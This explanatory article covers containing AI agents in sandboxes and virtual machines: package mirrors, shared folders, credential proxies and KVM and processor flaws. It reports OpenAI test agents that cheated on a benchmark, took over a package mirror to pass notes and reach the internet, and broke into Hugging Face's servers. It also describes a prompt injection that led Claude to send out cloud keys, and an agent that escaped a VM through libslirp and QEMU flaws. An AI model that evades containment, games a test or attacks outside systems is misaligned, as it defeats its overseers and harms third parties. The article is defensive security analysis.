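An agent that writes or tests software needs packages, which are ready-made pieces of code from public collections. A company can run a package mirror, an internal server that fetches packages and keeps copies, so that it doesn't have to give every sandbox internet access. Malicious packages can still come in through the mirror, and data can go out if the mirror accepts uploads or contacts outside servers on request.

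OpenAI used such a mirror in the environment where it tests its models. In July 2026 it was running ExploitGym, which tests how well agents find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describe the following events.

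| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs use the mirror to leave notes for each other and to reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this late in the month. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff decide they don't need to stop it. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents makes the mirror unavailable. OpenAI finds that agents had taken control of it, rebuilds it with tighter rules and resumes the tests. |
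| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the mirror again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the intrusion. It then discloses their role. |

The agents were looking for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. According to a summary Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company later concluded that the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test.

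The theft didn't improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the correct answer by cheating, but believed the grader would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version didn't do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes came from that group. The agents seem to have found the weak point in the network because they had a great deal of time to work on tasks they couldn't solve.

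#### The isolation OpenAI used

OpenAI's summary describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The technical report adds that each run had its own containers and that the testing sandbox had a parent virtual machine. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full administrator rights on that parent machine. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls stopped it, and it went through the mirror instead.

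Other agents had already reached the internet the day before through the mirror, a service they were permitted to use, so control of the parent machine wasn't necessary. OpenAI doesn't describe any escape through a hypervisor.

A week before the July intrusion began, an OpenAI engineer argued publicly for microVMs over containers and gVisor, according to the technology news site The Stack. OpenAI made microVMs compulsory for all workloads in that research environment only after the incident. MicroVMs would probably have made it harder for agents to take over the machine they ran on. But an agent in a microVM could still have sent the same requests to the mirror, and the hypervisor would have passed them on like any other traffic.

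#### How far an allowlist reaches

The sandboxes couldn't contact the internet directly, but they could reach it through the mirror. A guest can therefore reach whatever the services on its allowlist can reach. For each approved service, the operator has to ask what it can contact, who else can read what the guest leaves there, and what happens if the guest takes it over. A quick repair may give little protection. OpenAI put the rebuilt mirror online early on 6 July, and agents were on the internet again less than 48 hours later.

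The mirror also connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. Agents could write to it, so one agent's discovery became available to the others. Many sandboxes used the same login, which made it harder to tell them apart or cut one off. Making the mirror read-only for sandboxes and giving each its own login would avoid much of this.

OpenAI eventually removed the mirror from the environment and initially blocked all outgoing traffic. Its new design has two independent layers of network rules, one at the sandbox and one around the whole group of servers, so a single failure shouldn't open a route out. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its first emergency restrictions slowed research.

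Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that agents didn't need a live mirror and could instead ask an outside person or program to put the packages in a read-only location. This is safer because the guest never connects to a server with internet access. It is also slower, since an agent often discovers halfway through a task that one package needs another. A company could compromise by copying in popular packages every night, so that agents wait only for unusual ones.

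Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, told SC Media that the incident had less to do with models "going rogue" than with the controls around them. OpenAI's findings suggest that both the models' behavior and the controls mattered. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and harness from its products cut the rate at which models attacked outside systems more than a hundredfold. Even at the lower rate, a company that runs an evaluation many thousands of times can expect some attempts, and its network rules have to stop them.

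### Shared folders and the clipboard

A shared folder lets the agent work on the user's files without anyone copying them back and forth, but it puts the originals at risk. Cowork therefore offers three modes: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The third prevents an agent from deleting a folder by mistake, but presumably not from overwriting a spreadsheet with bad data.

A symbolic link in the shared folder can point to a file elsewhere on the host. Anthropic warns that the host must follow the link before it checks whether the agent may open the file. Otherwise, the agent could use the link to open a file outside the approved folder.

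A writable shared folder can also let the guest influence the host, because host programs may act on files the agent has written. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers told Anthropic about three flaws in Claude Code that let a project folder run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for that agreement. No virtual machine was involved, but the same danger applies if an agent in a guest writes settings that a host program later loads. Shared folders also survive resets, so an instruction that an attacker plants in one can affect the agent each time a fresh machine starts.

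The safest arrangement is to copy in only the files the task needs and inspect the results before copying them out. This takes a minute for three receipts, but if the user is editing a large software project while the agent works on it, they will have to merge two versions, so many users will prefer direct sharing. Read-only sharing is a good compromise when the agent needs many reference files but produces only one or two new ones, which it can save in a separate output folder.

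Operators can easily overlook the clipboard, which remote-desktop programs often share so that a person can copy text from the host and paste it into the guest. If the user copies a password for some other purpose, programs in the guest may be able to read it. A hostile guest could also replace a bank account number that the user is about to paste into a payment form on the host. The operator can turn sharing off, or allow it only into the guest and only when the user presses a button. Users then have to retype short pieces of text or move them in a file, which is a minor inconvenience on a desktop that mostly runs unattended.

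### Cloud metadata services

A virtual machine rented from a cloud provider can usually query a metadata service, at a special network address, for details such as the machine's name, region and startup settings. The service may also issue temporary credentials, so that programs on the machine can use the customer's storage or databases without a stored password.

This is convenient for trusted software but dangerous with an agent, because any program that can reach the address may be able to get the same credentials. During the Hugging Face intrusion, agents collected temporary credentials this way from servers they had taken over. In one case, the credentials let an agent read information about its own server, but their narrow permissions meant the system refused its requests for secrets and a broader list. Agents found much more powerful credentials elsewhere.

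The operator should block the guest's access to the metadata address with a rule enforced outside the guest. If the guest is the rented machine, the operator can turn off the metadata service or give the machine an identity with no permissions. A website allowlist may miss requests to this address because they never reach the public internet. Blocking the address barely affects a desktop agent, but some cloud tools will stop working until the operator provides their settings and credentials another way.

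### Browser sessions and stored keys

An agent that uses the employee's own browser profile can start work immediately because the cookies keep it logged in to the employee's accounts. It can do whatever those accounts allow, and a thief who copies a cookie may be able to use the account from another computer. In *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, Borah (2026) gives browsing with the employee's logged-in cookies as one reason not to treat Cowork as an ordinary chatbot.

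Keys for online services are at least as easy to steal because programs often keep them in plain files. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested this by sending an employee a harmless-looking prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt's routine steps included a request to read the employee's cloud keys and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the employee had submitted the prompt, the model had no obvious reason to treat the request as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have helped.

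#### Adding the key outside the guest

A proxy on the host or another server can let an agent use a key without ever having it.

1. The program in the guest sends its request without a real key.
2. The proxy checks the destination and the operation. It might allow the agent to read invoices but not to delete them.
3. The proxy adds the key and sends the request to the service.
4. The reply goes back to the guest, after the proxy has removed anything that would reveal the key.

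Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* describes using a proxy to hide Claude Code's own Anthropic key from the agent. A hostile agent can still misuse the service while the proxy is running, but it can't take the key and use it elsewhere.

The proxy has to decrypt requests to check and change them. Pluto Security examined Anthropic's hosted Managed Agents and found that all their outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that decrypts it. Some programs won't connect through such a proxy, and the operator has to write rules for each service. The proxy also has access to every password and document that passes through it, which makes it a valuable target. Anthropic found its own custom proxy less dependable than the hypervisor and other established tools around it. A company without network specialists would therefore do better to use a widely used proxy than to write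 its own.

Adding keys works well for services that programs call directly. It is harder with ordinary websites, which send the browser a new cookie after login and may use it in scripts on the page. The agent usually needs its own account on these sites.

#### Short-lived keys and separate accounts

If a thief copies a key at a random moment in its lifetime $T$, the key remains valid for another $T/2$ on average. That is 45 days for a 90-day key and seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute key. An automated thief can do a lot in seven minutes, so the key should also give access only to what the task needs, such as one folder rather than the whole company's storage. However, long tasks may stop when a key expires, unless a program outside the guest renews it, and a task may fail because someone forgot to grant a permission.

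A separate account works the same way for websites. The company gives the agent its own login to the expense site, with permission to draft claims but not approve them. The site's records show which actions were the agent's, and the company can close that account without locking out the employee. But the company may have to pay for another user, and an administrator has to set up permissions on every site. This often fails for personal accounts, because a bank or airline may not offer a limited login for a helper.

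### A browsing agent with and without controls

A buyer at a small company asks an agent to compare toner prices at three suppliers and order the cheapest on the company's purchasing site. The agent runs in a virtual machine on the buyer's laptop. A page on one supplier's site contains a hidden instruction to collect any documents and keys the agent can find and upload them to a file-sharing site.

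In the convenient setup, the guest has open internet access, the buyer's whole Documents folder, a shared clipboard and a copy of the buyer's browser profile. A settings file contains a key to the company's cloud storage that doesn't expire. If the agent follows the attacker's instruction, the attacker gets the documents, the cookies for the buyer's email and the storage key, and the agent can place orders as the buyer, all without any failure of the hypervisor.

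The careful setup uses the same virtual machine and changes the channels.

| Control | Effect on the attack | Cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Default-deny egress, with the three suppliers and the purchasing site allowed | The upload to the file-sharing site fails | Adding a fourth supplier means changing the list, and some pages may not load fully |
| One price list copied in, with no shared folder | The other documents aren't in the guest | The buyer has to choose the file and copy the results out |
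| Clipboard sharing off | Passwords copied on the laptop stay there | The buyer can't paste text into the desktop |
| Storage key kept in a proxy that allows only uploads of the final comparison | The agent has no key to steal | Someone has to set up and maintain the proxy |
| Proxy's own key limited to one folder and 15 minutes | A thief who broke into the proxy would get little | The proxy has to renew the key during long tasks |
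| Separate purchasing account with a €200 limit | The agent can't use the buyer's email or place large orders | An administrator has to create the account, and larger orders wait for approval |

The supplier's site is on the allowlist, so an attacker could still plant an instruction that gets the agent to type the other suppliers' prices into that site's search box. A planted instruction could also lead the agent to buy €200 of overpriced toner. The company could prevent both by having the buyer read the comparison and place the order, but the buyer would then be doing part of the agent's job.

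## Flaws in hypervisors and processors, and how the boundary is hardened

The setup for the toner agent relies on a working hypervisor. After taking over the guest's kernel, the planted program could look for a bug in the host software that handles the guest's requests. If the bug lets it run its own code on the laptop, it can read the buyer's original documents and cookies despite the limits on shared folders and the clipboard.

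*From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, distinguishes escapes into the VMM, into the host's operating system and into another guest. Anyone who controls the host controls all its guests, so damage spreads easily on a shared server. A hostile guest can attack the virtual devices, KVM, helper programs on the host or the processor, and a defence for one of these may not protect the others.

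### Virtual devices

A virtual device has to interpret data from the guest. If its code writes past the end of a block of memory while doing so, a hostile guest may be able to take over the VMM. The survey cites two such bugs in QEMU, one in its emulated Cirrus graphics card and one in its emulated NE2000 network card. The real cards date from the 1980s and 1990s, and few agents need an emulated version of either.

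Removing devices is the easiest defence. An operator who uses QEMU can leave out sound, USB and the emulated graphics card. A Linux guest can still draw its screen without the card by using Xvfb. Management tools often add devices by default, so the operator has to check which devices each guest has.

A guest still needs a disk and usually a network card. Even a VMM written in a memory-safe language such as Rust has to access the guest's memory directly, which Rust allows only in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler checks less. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model had found a flaw in code of this kind in an unnamed production VMM. The flaw let a hostile guest write to the VMM's memory and could easily crash the host, but the model could not build a working escape.

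AWS disclosed a flaw in Firecracker the same day and thanked Anthropic for reporting it, but did not say whether it was the same one. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), the flaw affected only an optional way of connecting virtual devices. With that option on, a guest with administrator rights could crash Firecracker. Under further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel, it might also run code on the host. AWS said none of its own services were vulnerable.

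The option can make disks and networks faster, so some operators had a good reason to use it. Small VMMs tend to grow as customers ask for speed and features, and each addition gives the guest more code to attack. Operators should leave new options off unless their agents need them.

The jail around Firecracker limits what a guest gains by taking over the VMM, but the jailer, the program that builds the jail, can have flaws too. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes one from January in which a symbolic link could lead the jailer to overwrite files elsewhere on the host.

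### KVM and nested virtualization

The jail can't protect against flaws in KVM itself. Several of the most serious KVM flaws of 2026 were in the code that supports nested virtualization, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. An agent might need this feature to test phone apps in an emulator, but not to file expenses.

When one virtual machine runs inside another, an address needs three translations, but the processor does only two, so KVM combines the last two translations into one in software. Suppose page 70 of the inner guest is page 5,000 of the agent's virtual machine, which is page 3,812,407 of the laptop's memory. KVM adds an entry mapping 70 directly to 3,812,407 to a shadow page table, which the processor uses. If the agent's virtual machine then moves the inner guest's page 70 to its own page 6,000, KVM has to find the old entry and correct it.

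A hostile guest can make such changes constantly and in any order. KVM's code is complicated because it has to keep thousands of entries consistent without slowing the guest down much.

#### Januscape

On 6 July 2026 the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Januscape, a flaw in this code. KVM sometimes kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, when that memory might already hold something else. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* warns that a guest could use the flaw to crash the host or possibly run code on it. The flaw was in Linux from 1 August 2010 until 16 June 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Januscape*.

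To exploit the Januscape flaw in Linux, an attacker needed administrator rights in the guest and a host that offered nested virtualization (University of Michigan, *Januscape Linux flaw*). Many agents already have those rights. Nested virtualization was off by default in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, but newer Linux kernels generally turn it on by default. The flaw affected Intel and AMD processors but not Arm ones.

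People who never used nested virtualization could still be at risk from someone else on the same server. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) describe every virtual machine on an Intel server that supported the feature as potentially exposed. An attacker who reached the host could take over all its guests, and crashing the host would stop them all.

Kim's public proof of concept crashed the host. In a post for Ubuntu users, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, Arnold (2026) mentions reports that a full exploit also existed. The security company Corgea supports those reports, citing Kim's account of using the flaw in a Google contest for attacks on KVM. Google saw no sign of real attacks on its customers, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, in its *Cybersecurity Announcement*, knew of none elsewhere.

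#### Waiting for the fix

The fix must be applied to the host's kernel, so updating the agent's desktop doesn't fix the flaw. Teams that rent virtual machines depend on their provider for the patch, while those that run their own hosts get it from their Linux distributor. Several of these dates come from Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026), EGI's *Linux kernel “Januscape” vulnerability* (2026) and AWS's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026).

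| Date in 2026 | Progress of the fix |
|---|---|
| 16 June | Developers correct the main version of Linux |
| 4 July | The correction appears in the stable kernels that distributors use |
| 6 July | Kim discloses the flaw, and Google is already patching its servers without stopping customers' machines |
| 7 July | Only some distributions have fixed kernels |
| 11 July | Ubuntu's fixes are still pending for every release |
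| 20–27 July | Five Amazon Linux kernels get the fix, and two others are still waiting |

The first Amazon Linux fixes came 34 days after the patch became public and 16 days after the stable kernels included it. Attackers can study a public patch to find the flaw it corrects. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the CVE identifiers and patches for known Linux flaws, and it wrote working exploits without help. One took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Carlini and colleagues say this work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, so a delay of several weeks is now much more dangerous.

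Operators who couldn't patch could turn off nested virtualization, but they had to stop every guest on the host, reload KVM with the new setting and restart the guests. EGI, which coordinates computing centres for European researchers, told its members they risked suspension if they didn't patch, apply this workaround or shut down the affected services within eight days.

For most desktop agents, nested virtualization should have been off from the start. A team that runs Firecracker inside a rented virtual machine is a harder case, because the provider has to leave the feature on. The team can still turn it off for its agents in the settings of the rented machine, which is the agents' host. But an agent that escaped from its microVM and gained administrator rights on the rented machine could then attack the provider's host.

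#### Other KVM flaws in 2026

Two other flaws affected the same part of KVM. Amazon engineers found one by fuzzing, or feeding a program many unusual inputs to see what breaks. Openwall's *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free* (2026), published in March, reports that a guest could use this flaw to corrupt the host's memory or crash the host. Exploiting it required nested virtualization or a host set up not to use the processor's own second page table.

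Kim disclosed the other, Zapscape, in August. The Hacker News (2026) reported that his demonstration could run commands on the host with full administrator rights. The underlying mistake dated from 2008 but became much more dangerous after a change in 2020, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-64561*. Google again patched its running servers and saw no attacks.

An Intel or AMD host with nested virtualization on was therefore vulnerable to three publicly known flaws between March and August. If each fix had taken 16 days to arrive, the host would have been exposed for

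$$3 \times 16 = 48\ \text{days}.$$

At two days each, the three would have totaled six days. A guest could not have reached any of them if nested virtualization had been off and the normal page tables had been in use.

Turning off a feature doesn't always help. In June, Kim disclosed ITScape, a flaw in KVM on Arm processors that didn't involve nested virtualization. It was in KVM's emulated interrupt controller, which passes signals from devices to the processor. CIQ's *Mitigating ITScape*, an advisory for Rocky Linux users, lists no setting that removes the risk. Operators had to install a new kernel and restart the host, preferably after moving its guests to a patched machine.

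CIQ released its first fixed kernel on 12 June, two days after the disclosure. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46316* lists 2 July as the date of one of the company's fixes. Until a host is patched, CIQ recommends running only trusted guests on it, which rules out any agent that reads the open web.

Changing the VMM would not have helped either. Nanos writes in *When the bug is real but the path isn't* (2026) that QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor and newer versions of Firecracker all gave guests access to the vulnerable code. Nanos co-founded a company that promotes minimal alternatives, but the point about KVM is sound, because removing unnecessary devices from a VMM doesn't remove the parts of KVM it uses.

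### Shared processors

Even if the host's software has no bugs, a guest may learn secrets from the processor it shares with the host. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results, but the work may have changed which data is in its cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can influence the guesses, measure how long later memory accesses take, and gradually work out data that belongs to another program. Researchers published the first attacks of this kind in 2018 under the name Spectre.

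In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a Spectre attack that works from inside a virtual machine. Processors keep some separation between a guest's history of guesses and the host's, but *VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2026) showed that this separation is incomplete. A hostile guest can influence the processor's guesses in the VMM that serves it. The researchers used this to read QEMU's memory, without any special changes to the hypervisor. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* lists AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's older Coffee Lake generation as vulnerable.

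The demonstration leaked 32 bytes a second and obtained a disk-encryption key in about 18 minutes, according to OODA Loop's *VMScape*. At that speed, reading a 32-byte key takes one second, so the attack must have spent most of the time on other steps, such as finding the key. Reading a gigabyte would take

$$\frac{10^9\ \text{bytes}}{32\ \text{bytes/s}} \approx 3.1 \times 10^7\ \text{s},$$

or about a year. An attack like this is a serious threat to keys and passwords but a poor way to steal a folder of documents.

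#### Clearing the history

Linux can clear the processor's stored branch predictions after a guest stops running, so that the guest can't use them to influence the VMM. Linux Journal's *VMScape* describes two settings: one clears them on every exit from the guest, and the other only just before the kernel passes control to an ordinary host program such as the VMM. The second usually slows the system less because KVM handles many exits by itself. Linux Adictos reports a typical slowdown of about 1% from the defence. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) says existing processor features are sufficient and that Linux has patches to use them.

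Xen was not vulnerable, because it runs the equivalent software in a separate guest and already clears the history when it switches between guests.

#### Separate cores and separate servers

Many processors can run two threads on one core at the same time, and those threads share the core's cache and branch-prediction history. A provider can turn this feature off, or allow only one customer's guests on each core. Dedicated cores still share a larger cache and main memory with the processor's other cores. Giving each customer a separate server prevents customers from sharing those too.

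Neither measure stops VMScape, because the guest attacks its own VMM. An operator who dedicates a server to one agent should still install the Linux patches and keep the model key and website passwords on another computer.

Some processor flaws do more than leak data. Google Cloud's bulletins for May and June 2026 list a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors that could weaken security boundaries, and another in some Arm processors that could let a program write to memory belonging to more privileged software. Customers can do little about such flaws, so they also depend on how quickly the provider patches them.

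### Helper programs on the host

A virtual machine may also depend on host software its owner doesn't know about. QEMU can give a guest network access through libslirp, a library that reads each packet the guest sends and opens the corresponding connection from the host. Because libslirp runs inside the QEMU process and the guest controls the packets' contents, a bug in libslirp can be as serious as one in QEMU's own code.

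Artem Dinaburg, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, did not know what the library libslirp was until an AI agent escaped through it on his computer, which ran Debian 12, an older version of the Linux distribution. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* explains that Debian's copy of libslirp had a known flaw and a second one that the library's developers had already fixed without marking it as a security problem. Distributions like Debian keep old versions of software and add security fixes to them, so they can easily miss a fix that isn't marked as one.

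Operators can reduce this risk by listing every program that handles a guest's data and replacing the ones they don't need. For networking, passt does a similar job to libslirp but runs as a separate process with its own restrictions, so a flaw in it doesn't immediately give an attacker control of QEMU.

Ordinary restrictions on host programs help too. The agent also reached a printing service with a known flaw on Dinaburg's computer, but AppArmor, which enforces fixed rules about which files each program may use, kept the agent from the files it needed.

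### An agent against a virtual machine

The escape through libslirp was part of a test that Trail of Bits published in August 2026. Dinaburg had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. He told the agent that it was in a hacking contest and had to break out of a virtual machine and read a file on the host. The agent started on the host, with a login that gave it full control of the virtual machine. Dinaburg gave it little other help, but he upgraded the software after each success and rebooted the computer when it froze.

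| Setup | Result | Flaws the agent used |
|---|---|---|
| QEMU and KVM on Debian 12 | Host froze after about an hour | Januscape |
| The same, with Debian's latest kernel | Escape | Two in libslirp, both already known to its developers |
| Newest QEMU and libslirp, with few features | Escape | Four in QEMU, KVM and libslirp, three of them previously unknown |
| Firecracker | Host froze, no escape | Linux kernel flaws, all fixed in newer versions |

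In the test, the agent escaped from QEMU and KVM twice and caused one crash, although Dinaburg credits it with three escapes. He believes the agent would have succeeded with Januscape after more work. This is plausible because it had already built an exploit and only the last step failed. Januscape needs nested virtualization, so the host must have had it on, and turning it off would have prevented the crash.

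The agent worked for about 12 hours on the rebuilt software. It abandoned several approaches, read source code and research papers, and found other flaws that it didn't use. One was in QEMU's display code, which it couldn't reach because Dinaburg had set up the virtual machine without a display.

#### Was the test fair?

Dinaburg told the agent to escape, so the test measures whether it could, not how often an agent would try. The same is true of SandboxEscapeBench. Ability is the more useful measure for a sandbox designed to withstand a hostile agent, because an attacker can supply the instruction to escape. In OpenAI's July incident, agents also took over the machine around their sandbox while working on other tasks.

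Starting the agent on the host is a bigger problem. The agent may have seen details of the host that it would otherwise have had to discover, and it could have cheated by reading the file directly. Dinaburg accepted this risk because he expected the virtual machine to crash and could check the final exploit for cheating. The agent also kept its session when the virtual machine crashed, which is realistic because an agent whose harness runs on another server would keep its session too.

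The old distribution largely explains the first two results. It explains less of the third, because Dinaburg had built the newest versions of QEMU and libslirp himself. But he had kept Debian's kernel, and newer kernels already had a fix for one of the four flaws, so a fully updated host would have stopped that particular attack. The agent might then have found another way, given how many flaws it had already discovered, but the test doesn't show whether it would have.

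Dinaburg had also turned off the processor's defences against attacks like Spectre. The agent noticed and tried to read the host's memory with such an attack, but the method was too unreliable. The successful escapes used software flaws, so leaving the defences on would probably have made little difference.

This was one model on one computer, so it gives no success rate, but it shows that a standard QEMU setup on an ordinary Linux computer can't reliably contain a capable agent that has hours to attack it. A cloud provider that patches running servers within days and watches for crashes would be harder to attack, though the agent could still have used the previously unknown flaws until somebody found and fixed them.

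#### What the Firecracker result means

Trail of Bits doesn't say how long the agent spent on Firecracker, and Dinaburg thinks it might have escaped with more time. Its failure to escape is still encouraging, since the same agent broke through QEMU twice. But the agent froze the host, which on a shared server would have stopped every customer's work. Newer kernels had fixes for all the flaws involved, so prompt patching would have prevented the freeze.

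In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) endorses Dinaburg's warning about ordinary virtual machines, quoting the conclusion and saying the approach "won't work". That is too broad if it includes Firecracker, which the agent did not escape.

*"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum*, by Edera, responds that Firecracker still depends on KVM in the host's kernel. Edera, which sells a competing hypervisor, claims that its guests use no emulated devices by default and that a kernel bug in one guest stays in that guest. It also says Trail of Bits audited its product and found no high-priority problems, but provides the full audit only on request. Dinaburg's test did not include Edera's hypervisor, so it can't show whether the product would have done better.

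Dinaburg reported the new QEMU and libslirp flaws to developers, and other defenders can use the same kind of model to search their own code. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition. They may be right about old code that rarely changes. But KVM keeps changing, and an April 2024 update introduced the mistake behind ITScape, so developers will have to keep searching.

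### Choosing a stronger boundary

Trail of Bits recommends Linux distributions that deliver updates quickly, which is good advice for hosts that run hostile guests. Although some older kernels were safe from ITScape because they predated the faulty update, faster updates are still better on balance. The agent in Dinaburg's test repeatedly relied on flaws that newer versions had already fixed.

Beyond patching, an operator can change the software around the guest or limit what an escape would reach.

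| Option | Main benefit | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal VMM such as Firecracker | Far fewer devices to attack | Flaws in KVM or the processor | Limited choice of guest systems |
| Hypervisor other than KVM | Avoids KVM's flaws | The other hypervisor's own flaws | New tools and staff training |
| Short-lived machines | Less time to find a way out | A ready-made exploit | Interrupted long tasks |
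| One customer per host | An escape doesn't expose other customers | Damage to the host and the customer's own data | Unused capacity |
| Physically separate computer | The user's main computer isn't the host | Attacks over the network | Hardware and slower resets |

#### Different software

Firecracker is the natural first choice for a Linux desktop. Its design supports this choice, as does the limited evidence from Dinaburg's test. Windows needs a larger VMM, such as Cloud Hypervisor.

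Replacing KVM makes sense only if the alternative is better maintained or exposes less code. In its July 2026 bulletins, Google Cloud rated a group of flaws in VMware's hypervisor and management software as critical, and there was no workaround. A smaller hypervisor has less code that could contain flaws, but fewer outsiders may have tested it. Buyers should ask a vendor for a complete audit and for evidence from attacks on the finished product.

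#### Less time

Trail of Bits also advises limiting how long an agent can work and giving it a fresh environment each time. A 30-minute limit would have stopped Dinaburg's agent before its first crash and long before the 12-hour effort succeeded. But the agent was trying to build a reusable exploit, which might take only minutes to run once finished. Agents can also save their progress outside the machine, as OpenAI's did, so the time limit works best with strict network rules.

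Large training systems often restart machines automatically after a crash, which could give an agent repeated chances to perfect an attack. If a host crashes or freezes, the operator should save its logs and investigate before running the same task again. This would be slow if hosts often crashed for reasons unrelated to attacks, so a large operation might investigate only kernel crashes and repeated failures on one task.

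#### Separate hosts and computers

On a server with 128 desktops, one escape exposes the other 127. If they all belong to the same company and handle the same data, the company may accept that risk. If they belong to different customers, giving each customer a separate server limits the damage to the customer whose agent escaped. It also removes side channels between customers. But a customer with only two agents would leave most of a large server idle.

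For one person at home, a cheap second computer is a sensible option for an agent that runs overnight on material from strangers. Running the agent in a virtual machine on that computer is better than running it directly, because the owner can still use snapshots. If the agent escapes the virtual machine, it reaches a computer with no family photographs or saved passwords. The second computer should also be on a separate part of the home network, because otherwise the agent could attack the main computer over the network.

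After a suspected escape, the owner has to reinstall the second computer's operating system as well as delete the virtual machine. An agent with full control of that computer might also have changed its firmware, and reinstalling the operating system wouldn't undo that.

#### Keeping the rules in another virtual machine

Airlock, a November 2026 design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, is meant to protect the controls around the agent even if both its virtual machine and the host are compromised. It puts the agent in one virtual machine and a supervisor in another. The supervisor holds the credentials, checks every file and network request against the user's rules, and keeps the log. Both virtual machines use a feature of newer Arm processors that prevents even the host's hypervisor from reading or changing their private memory. The agent's virtual machine has no disk or network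 connection of its own, and its requests go to the supervisor without passing through the host's devices.

An agent that escaped to the host might still reach the internet, but it would not have the user's credentials and could not change the record of its earlier actions. Airlock also sends evidence of each entry to an outside ledger, so an investigator can detect later changes to the record even if the agent takes over the supervisor.

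Abdollahi and colleagues measured their prototype's performance on a small development board that imitates part of the Arm feature. File access and short network messages slowed by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by 51 to 70%. The lost bandwidth might hardly affect an agent that sends screenshots and form entries, but it would slow one that downloads large datasets.

Airlock doesn't prevent crashes, physical attacks or misuse of a website the agent is allowed to use, and it reduces side channels without eliminating them. It also relies on the processor and its built-in software. Google Cloud's bulletins for April and May 2026 describe three flaws in AMD's version of this technology that could let a malicious hypervisor interfere with protected guests. These flaws don't affect Airlock's Arm prototype, but the Arm processor flaw from June could bypass one of the memory checks that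 protected virtual machines rely on.

Abdollahi and colleagues have not yet adapted the design to AMD or Intel processors and say they would need those companies' cooperation. Until something similar is available, a team can get part of the benefit by running the proxy, credentials and logs on a separate physical server, so that the agent would have to break into a second machine over the network to reach them.
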